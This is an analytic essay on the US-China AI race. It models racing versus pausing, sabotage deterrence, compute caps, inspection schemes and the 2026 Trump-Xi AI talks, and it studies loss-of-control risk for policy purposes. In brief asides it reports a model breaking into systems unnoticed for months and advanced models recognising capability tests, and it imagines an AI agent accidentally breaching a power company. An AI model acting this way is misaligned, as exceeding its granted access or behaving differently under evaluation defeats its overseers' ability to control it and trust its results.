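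How long the work takes matters more than any of these refinements. Amodei's estimate of a year or two is longer than most estimates of America's present lead, so his plan fits best with the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes export controls will secure. Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the work needs many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he doubts that the companies' vague plans to have AI speed up safety research will shorten it to a year or two. If he is right, no plausible American lead would be long enough, and only an agreement with China would provide enough time. Both estimates rest mostly on judgement, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

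### Cheap precautions and a pause

Many safety rules would use up very little of America's lead over China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander worked out the cost of rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

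Alexander estimated that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train the next major model. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. America had about ten times as much computing power as China, so rules that made training 2% more expensive would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

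Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each percentage increase adds the same amount of time, losing 2% shortens the lead by about three to six days. He adds that safety rules might help America in the race, because they require companies to protect their models from theft. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut America's advantage to about twofold, and he notes that Sacks opposed safety rules while working to loosen the chip controls.

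He admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that more rules might follow. Ten rules that each made training 10% more expensive would reduce a tenfold advantage to about fourfold. On the same scale, that would mean losing five to ten months.

The strongest objection is that a test causes little delay only when the model passes. If one model in five fails, and each failure takes three months to fix, the average delay is 18 days per model, but a model that fails loses half of a six-month lead. A rule that never stopped a model would cause almost no delay but would also do little for safety. Alexander's estimate is persuasive about the bills he discusses, which mostly require disclosure and testing. It applies less well to the law Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, which would make outsiders test models for loss of control and let the government block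 dangerous ones. Even so, that law would cause long delays only when testers found something wrong.

Pacing goes further than testing because it slows companies down even when their models pass the tests. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not fitting a giant rocket engine. In November Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days. Lifland modelled several such delays, and his figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

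| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or self-improving AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing rules | 3 to 6 days, if models pass | Alexander's figures |
| Starting one major training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Complete halt for 12 months | 12 months | By definition |

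Delaying the training run shortens the lead so little because research continues in the meantime. A six-month lead would be long enough for any of these measures except the twelve-month halt, and three months would be enough for most of them.

Suppose a testing rule makes loss of control 1 percentage point less likely and a decisive Chinese victory 0.1 percentage points more likely. The rule is worth having unless a Chinese victory would be more than ten times as bad as losing control of AI. Even someone who thinks Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction should support it, provided they accept that loss of control is a real danger and that the rule would reduce it. A twelve-month American pause is much harder to defend by this reasoning, because it would use up more than America's whole lead if China kept going at full speed.

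## How China would respond to an American race

An American pause would use up America's lead only if China kept going, and whether China keeps going may depend on what America does. The comparison of dangers so far has treated China's choice as fixed. Racing looks considerably worse when the comparison includes China's reaction.

The model by Roussel and colleagues illustrates how much a Chinese response weakens the case for racing. If the two countries are equally capable and China pauses, racing is worthwhile if loss of control is less than 2.6 times as bad as a Chinese victory. If China races too, the chance of a controlled Chinese victory falls only from 50% under a mutual pause to 42.5%, while the chance of losing control rises from zero to 15%. Racing is then worthwhile only if loss of control is less than half as bad as a Chinese victory.

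The argument for racing depends heavily on whether China would race even if America didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into one it isn't running. If Kyle Chan is right that export controls greatly accelerated China's own chip programme, American policy has already had a similar effect.

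### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think a race is inevitable usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, each country does better by racing whether its rival races or pauses, so both race, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

In a trust game, a country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. It races only if it fears that the rival will cheat.

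A simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues shows how the two games differ. Suppose America and China are equally capable. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A country that races alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which subtracts C from each country's payoff, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

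If China pauses, America gets 0.5 on average by pausing too. By racing it would win for certain but keep control only 85% of the time, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is therefore better once C is above about 2.33. (C starts from defeat, so at 2.33 a catastrophe is 3.33 times as large a loss as defeat when both are measured from victory.)

If China races and America pauses, America's payoff is −0.15C, because China wins and may lose control. If America races too, its payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, since the risk of an accident is the same either way.

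| What the countries do | Value to America if C is 1 | Value to America if C is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only America races | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| Only China races | −0.15 | −0.6 |

When C is 1, America does better by racing whatever China does, and since China faces the same payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, each country does better in a mutual pause than by racing alone, so neither wants to race if it trusts the other to pause. The danger of an accident turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, even if neither government feels more goodwill toward the other.

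A trust game can still end in a race. If C is 3, America should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that China will pause. The threshold falls to 63% if C is 4 and to 27% if C is 10. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a mutual race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will show restraint.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue from the race advocates' own premises that the contest for superintelligence is a trust game. Those premises are that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A Chinese government that fits this description would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and would have good reason to attack the project or steal its results.

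They consider three ways America might race without risking war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing to build it, and America has no need to race either.
- America might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman doubt this is possible, because China could watch its energy use, data centres, supply chains and researchers.
- China might hold back from attacking because it thinks it can still win. The race would then be very close, and America would have no time to spare for safety.

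Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, an American project also speeds up China's. But if America makes theft impossible, China has more reason to attack, and gathering the project in one place for security makes it an easier target.

The argument has gaps. If China thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of being decisive, it might spend heavily on AI without considering war. It might also steal enough American AI technology to stay reassured but too little to catch up. The argument applies to people who are sure that the winner takes everything, but mostly not to those who want a modest, continuing advantage over China.

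The strength of the trap also depends on how likely war would be. Katzke and Futerman imagine that America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If America doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results that America considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would build it. If building it also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 24%, and the government should hold back. A 5% chance of war would not change its decision.

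### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model, in which one country may be ahead and racing doesn't guarantee victory. It has four variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** is how much better it is to win than to lose. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- **The cost of uncontrolled AI, C,** falls on both countries.
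- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** is how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. More uncertainty makes the outcome more like a lottery.

Racing works like extra capability. With σ at 0.1, it raises a country's chance of beating an equal, pausing rival from 50% to 82%.

The appendix to their paper derives the values of C at which a country changes its choice. Let q be a country's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 divided by σ. The country pauses alongside a pausing rival if

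C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. (These match the earlier ratios of 2.6 and about ten, which measured losses relative to victory.) The higher threshold exists because a country that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, and does so safely. If C is large enough, that chance of a safe ending is worth more than a better chance of victory.

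Roussel and colleagues call the four possible situations Preemption, where both race; Trust; Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. Their equations give these ranges of C for three sizes of lead:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
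| 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 88% | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

With a large lead, America could rationally pause at a fairly low C, even if China raced. This partly supports the idea that a lead makes caution possible. But China would be tempted to exploit the pause, since racing while America paused would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. China would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe was much worse than defeat.

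The winner's advantage, W, also matters. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the trust game between equals begins at a C of 0.81, and both sides pause when C is above 5.9. Evidence that followers in AI catch up quickly suggests that W is below 1. Doubling the uncertainty has an even larger effect, lowering the two thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16. Governments act on what they believe, so officials who insist that superintelligence is close and that the winner takes everything make a race more likely, even if both claims are wrong.

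Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, and several governments' AI safety institutes. Their evidence about governments is mixed, though, since it includes Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked. Other modelling supports the broader idea that shared danger helps cooperation. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) accounts for risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

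### How much safety racers give up

Most governments and companies would choose something between a full pause and a reckless race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice by letting each team set its safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team also has an ability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum. The team with the highest ability minus safety level builds the first AI. If the winning team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

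Teams may also be hostile to each other. At a hostility of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A maximum ability of 2 means that differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions. For that case, the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
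|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility makes teams take more risks to stop each other winning. Extra teams usually do too, because each has a smaller chance of winning if it stays careful. (When teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to keep up.)

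Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when every team knows every other team's abilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by the hostility, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If hostility falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. Teams that don't know who is close behind them have less reason to cut precautions so sharply. America and China know a good deal about each other's released models, so their position is closer to the table's last column than to its first.

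Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In their model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes no risks, which partly supports the case for seeking a large lead. But a lead that seems comfortable may be too small if the countries are hostile.

An experiment with human players suggests that the country that is behind in an AI race may be more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and they chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing. They also responded to their opponent's previous move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments. But if Chinese developers react the same way, export controls that keep them behind could also make them less careful, which would offset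 some of the safety America hopes to gain from its lead.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that can't win an AI race may still be able to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Schmidt and Wang opposed an all-out race even though both had publicly pressed Washington to compete harder with China.

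They reason that a superintelligence project threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the country building it keeps control, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. China would therefore have grounds to stop an American project without having to decide which of these was more likely. It could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
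2. Secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Attack data centres on a large scale, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect its AI data centres. A data centre above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground might take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They therefore reject a Manhattan Project for AI, since China could watch the site by satellite and wouldn't wait to accept America's terms. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

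In the simplified game, the threat of sabotage can make pausing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.7 to America, and a mutual pause is worth 0.5. If China has a 60% chance of stopping the project, and the damage would leave America with 0.3, racing is worth only 0.46. America would then do better to pause, even if it neither trusted China nor feared an accident.

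*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the standoff works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. The paper suggests that countries could improve both abilities. The ability to see what the other side is doing looks harder to measure and improve, because an intelligence explosion might begin in software, inside existing data centres. AI also already does much of the engineering at American laboratories, so there may be no clear moment when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance.

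Secret sabotage is also a weak deterrent because its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a company that can't tell sabotage from bad luck may try again, or blame China for its own mistake. China would have to make the threat visible to deter anyone, and visible attacks are the most likely to start a war.

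Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to manage these dangers by agreeing on what each level of attack means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience. They want America to prepare to counter rivals' AI weapons and avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, without making victory the aim. Someone who believes superintelligence is decisive will reply that no amount of resilience would protect the country that came second.

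### Whether China would strike first

A country has more reason to launch a preventive attack as its rival's lead grows. Suppose again that C is 1 and America is racing. China can expect 0.275 from racing too if it is level with America, but −0.15 if it is hopelessly behind. An attack with a 60% chance of restoring an even, safe contest is worth 0.24 before counting the danger of war. An equal China would therefore rather race than attack, but a China that could no longer catch up would gain 0.39 by attacking. It would still gain if the attack carried a 3% chance of a war ten times as bad as defeat, but not if that chance were 5%.

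A lead of 12 to 24 months might give American researchers enough time to make AI safe. But it might also convince Beijing that it had lost the race and had a year or two to respond, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants safety through a lead.

Governments and thinkers have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that America considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. America did neither, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. But Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which America did risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining an advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. The players presumably took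 superintelligence seriously, but real leaders might not.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war may not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy the project, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that would shape this risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette's work at the sceptical end of a very wide range of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other.

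Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), suggests that explaining powerful AI to leaders could be dangerous if believing in it makes war more likely. A briefing might persuade a president both that AI could escape control, which favours a mutual pause, and that a rival's AI could be decisive, which favours racing or attacking. Keeping leaders ignorant is not a good solution, since they would then have no reason to prevent an accident.

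A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. They add that AI power is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side might believe it would win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country that feared losing its nuclear forces might let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

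To make China less afraid, Patell and Guest suggest that America commit itself not to destroy its rivals even if AI gave it the power to. They call this restraint, but it doesn't require America to slow down. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because America might gain far more by breaking it than it would lose in reputation, and a future president might want different things. Private ownership of the laboratories offers little reassurance, because Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, Google's British-based laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

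A promise might still help if China were unsure of the danger. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that America would then get it, and a 40% chance that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 6%. If America's promises halved the last figure to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 3%, which might be low enough to keep China from attacking. American talk of global AI dominance presumably raises Beijing's estimate of the risk.

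### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues' result depends heavily on the assumption that pausing is perfectly safe. In the simplified version of their model, if a winner that paused still had a 5% chance of losing control, C would have to exceed 3.75, up from 2.33, for a mutual pause to be better than racing alone. If the remaining risk were 10%, the threshold would be 8. The case for pausing therefore depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to reduce that risk.

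Their model also ends when one country builds superintelligence. If the loser then built its own with the same 15% risk, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 28%. But a winner with a decisive advantage might stop the loser from trying.

Real countries can also respond to each other many times before anyone wins. This could make cooperation easier, because a country that sees its rival speed up can do the same before it has lost. But Roussel and colleagues expect the incentive to pause to weaken once getting ahead of the rival would bring more benefit than further safety work. An agreement might hold for years and then collapse just before superintelligence arrived.

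AI is also valuable long before anyone builds superintelligence. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* includes what countries earn from their investments along the way, which the simple game leaves out. Companies would lose sales in a pause even if nobody ever built superintelligence, so some of them would resist it for reasons unrelated to China. Treating each country as a single player leaves out the interests of these companies and of politicians who have to win the next election.

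In most of the models, both governments also agree on how bad a loss of control would be (C). Suppose China believes C is 5, while the American president thinks loss of control is a hoax and acts as though C were zero. In the simplified game, America races whatever China does. China would have paused alongside a partner it trusted, but it can see that America won't pause, so it races too.

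## Whether both countries could slow down together

People who defend racing China on AI usually compare it with an American pause that China ignores. They leave out a mutual slowdown, which is the best outcome for both countries if they are in a trust game. A mutual slowdown would also address Vance's objection in Rome that China might not pause.

A working agreement would have to limit something that affects how fast AI improves. Each country would need a way to check that the other is complying and a plan for what to do if it cheats. Both would also need rules for their own companies and for the rest of the world.

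### Choosing what to limit

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that America and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Wenger thinks AI that improves itself will need huge additions of computing power, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. He expects companies to benefit too, because their customers will need years to absorb what today's models can do, while the cost of racing keeps growing. He admits that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but he would rather have a managed fall now than a worse one later.

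Research would continue in existing data centres. Suppose a laboratory's computing power normally triples every year, and better methods double what each chip can do. Its effective resources then grow sixfold a year. Without any added computing power, they would still double each year, so a normal year's progress would take about two years and seven months, or 19 months longer than usual. That delay is within the year or two Amodei hopes for. It would be shorter if companies replaced old chips with new ones that do more work on the same electricity, or if AI researchers found better methods faster than people do.

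The countries could instead limit the size of training runs, but companies can also improve a model after its main training run. A limit on what any model can do would address the danger most directly, but it would depend on tests of ability, which advanced models can often recognise.

The choice of limit also decides which country benefits. Suppose America is six months ahead:

| What the agreement limits | What happens to America's lead |
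|---|---|
| The ability of the best model | China reaches the ceiling in about six months and the lead disappears |
| The speed of progress, which both countries halve | China needs twelve months to reach America's present level |
| New data centres | America keeps about seven times as much computing power as China |

Sceptics say that any delay would help China because it is behind. This is true of a cap on AI capability, since China would catch up to the cap and the two countries would be level if they later lifted it. But an agreement would directly provide the time for safety work that a lead is supposed to create, and could provide much more than six months.

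A freeze on data centres would require China to agree to stay behind America. In 1922 America, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's navy resented its lower limit, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. China might agree to a freeze only if it could build more than America for a while, which American officials who want to keep their lead would find hard to accept.

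### What each side could check

Wenger bases his proposed inspections on those under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries declare their nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material with seals and cameras and sends inspectors, sometimes at short notice. Under his plan, countries would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, keep records of their processors and memory chips, and admit inspectors from a similar organisation.

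Data centres of that size are easier to find than uranium plants because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Cottier and Bye's satellite estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger was uncertain by a factor of about four, but inspectors who could walk in and count would be much more accurate.

Wenger's comparison makes the politics look easier than they would be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections mainly cover countries that have promised never to build a bomb. America and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate agreements, and at first they checked compliance by satellite. They didn't agree to regular inspections on each other's territory until a 1987 treaty. Inspections can also fail. Iraq ran a secret uranium-enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after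 the 1991 Gulf War.

Wenger also thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material, because advanced chips pass through a few bottlenecks in the supply chain. That was truer when China bought nearly all its AI chips from Nvidia. China now makes many of its own, so it would have to open its factories' records to inspectors, who would also need to find the chips already smuggled into the country.

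Each country would find it hardest to check what the other's computers are doing. From outside, a data centre running existing models for customers looks the same as one training a more powerful model. Safeguards built into chips might one day let a country prove how it had used the chips without revealing its secrets, but most chips now in use weren't designed for this.

| What to check | Can each side check it now? |
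|---|---|
| Construction of very large data centres | Yes, mostly by satellite |
| The number of chips in a declared data centre | Only roughly, unless inspectors can go in |
| A country's whole stock of chips | Partly, from sales and factory records |
| Whether a data centre is training a new model | Not reliably |
| Research into better methods on existing computers | No |

People usually imagine cheating as a secret data centre. Amodei warned in July that the most dangerous models might be trained in secret, according to *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. If China hid a site with a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, the site would be larger than Horinger, which outsiders found, and would take thirty months to complete a training run that Colossus 2 completes in three.

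A country could cheat more easily by misusing a declared data centre. It could also set a few thousand copies of an existing model to work on better methods, which takes far less computing power than training a new model. Wenger's limit is therefore much better at preventing a large industrial build-up than at preventing an intelligence explosion that begins in software. The limit would be most useful before AI can do most AI research by itself.

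### How inspections reduce the need for trust

Inspections don't have to be perfect to make an agreement worthwhile. In the simplified game, C is the cost of uncontrolled AI. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again on equal terms. A country does better by keeping its promise if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

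0.425 × (1 − d) / (0.075 + 0.15C)

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if C is 1 | Trust needed if C is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 80% | 38% | 13% |

If C is 4, inspections that catch half of all cheating in time halve the trust each country needs in the other. Inspections can make the agreement worth keeping even in the prisoner's dilemma, where C is 1. With an 80% chance of catching a cheat, a country should keep to the agreement if it is at least 38% sure that its rival will.

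These results depend heavily on what counts as "in time". If inspectors take six months to discover that one country is cheating, and the honest country takes three months to restart its work, the cheating country has a nine-month head start. That would be tolerable if leads in AI are temporary, but not if a few months can be decisive. People who accept the race argument's first premise therefore have the most to gain from a mutual slowdown, but also the most to fear from one that is badly inspected.

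The countries would also need responses milder than a return to racing. If the only punishment is ending the agreement, a government may overlook small violations to preserve it. Milder responses could include demanding an extra inspection or halting chip sales until the other side explains itself.

### Companies and other countries

An agreement between governments would slow OpenAI and Alibaba only if each government made its own companies obey, which in America would probably take a new law. The next president could also drop a deal that Trump made. Beijing can give its companies orders more easily, but foreigners would find it harder to learn whether those companies had obeyed.

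Companies would also need rules on publishing models. Once a company has released a model's parameters, no later agreement can call them back.

*The Epoch Brief* estimates that about 18% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is outside America and China, which is more than China has, though it is spread across many countries. Wenger would invite those countries to join the agreement and let them build more data centres to serve their own people. An American company could then build in the Persian Gulf under another country's allowance, much as Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count computing power by who uses it as well as where it is.

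### Who has asked for a slowdown and who objects

In February 2026 Amodei said that he was open to a slowdown with China if both sides could verify it. In July he and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories said that AI research might soon be automated and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

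The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much smaller request than an actual slowdown. They conceded that the world lacks the tools to do this today, so their statement also supports the sceptics' view that nobody could enforce a strict agreement yet. But the tools will take time to build, and governments that start only once they are frightened may finish too late.

According to The AI Daily Brief, some critics asked why the employees didn't stop working on the technology. These critics overlook the reason the employees gave, that a company that stops alone mainly loses its place to a competitor. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, objected that a global body would restrain America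 and leave China free. That would be a strong objection to an agreement without inspections, but it is a weak objection to research on how to inspect.

Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. In the Global Times article by Qi, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua said American companies want "others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't bought an overwhelming lead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

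Chinese commentators have some basis for charging that a slowdown is really a plan to contain China. Amodei's September essay asked for tighter chip controls as well as a slower pace, and a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he meant China to slow down more. But the charge doesn't explain why so many employees asked for limits on their own work. It also conflicts with Trump's earlier suggestion that the campaign for a slowdown might be a Chinese scheme, since the same terms can't be both.

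The suspicion makes it hard to decide what talks should cover. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls. A Chinese expert summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and also preferred narrow steps, such as exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Such talks are easier to start, but they are poorly suited to limiting computing power, because the two governments could hardly agree on how many chips each may use while refusing to discuss which chips America will sell.

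### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments held one official AI dialogue under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts. More than two years passed without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

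Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said then that the talks would aim to stop powerful models spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals (Quartz, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place that September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

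Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. China's State Council, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), confirmed both but called the first an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

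A channel for communicating about incidents could be useful even if the two countries never slow down. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company by mistake, Washington might think Beijing had ordered an attack. The expert in AI Safety in China warned of this kind of misunderstanding, which the attack on Hugging Face made easier to imagine. A quick message from Beijing explaining the mistake could help if Washington believed it.

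Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify for reporting through the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. A company can take months to notice a break-in by its own model, as Anthropic did, so a government might have nothing to report until long after the damage. The channel also doesn't let either side check anything for itself.

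The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua doesn't say how they would do this, or whether the exchange planned for November took place. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation.

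Trump sounded less cooperative in public. He told other Asia-Pacific leaders that day that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that America opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. The Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı instead reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

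A president who opposes only globalist rules might still make a deal with Xi, while one who opposes all robust regulation would have trouble making American companies comply with the deal. Either way, the president's objection to anything that would "control" AI seems to rule out a binding limit on its development.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that picks its own targets might violate the first promise but not the second.

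Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement, so the evidence for it is Bessent's word. He may well be right, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side could easily check such a promise. An officer who approved an AI's plan in two seconds would still count as "involved" in the decision, and satellites can't show how long he considered it.

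| Outcome | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Coordination to keep AI under human control (November) | Trump spoke publicly of managing "bad elements" | Xi called for it |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's report |

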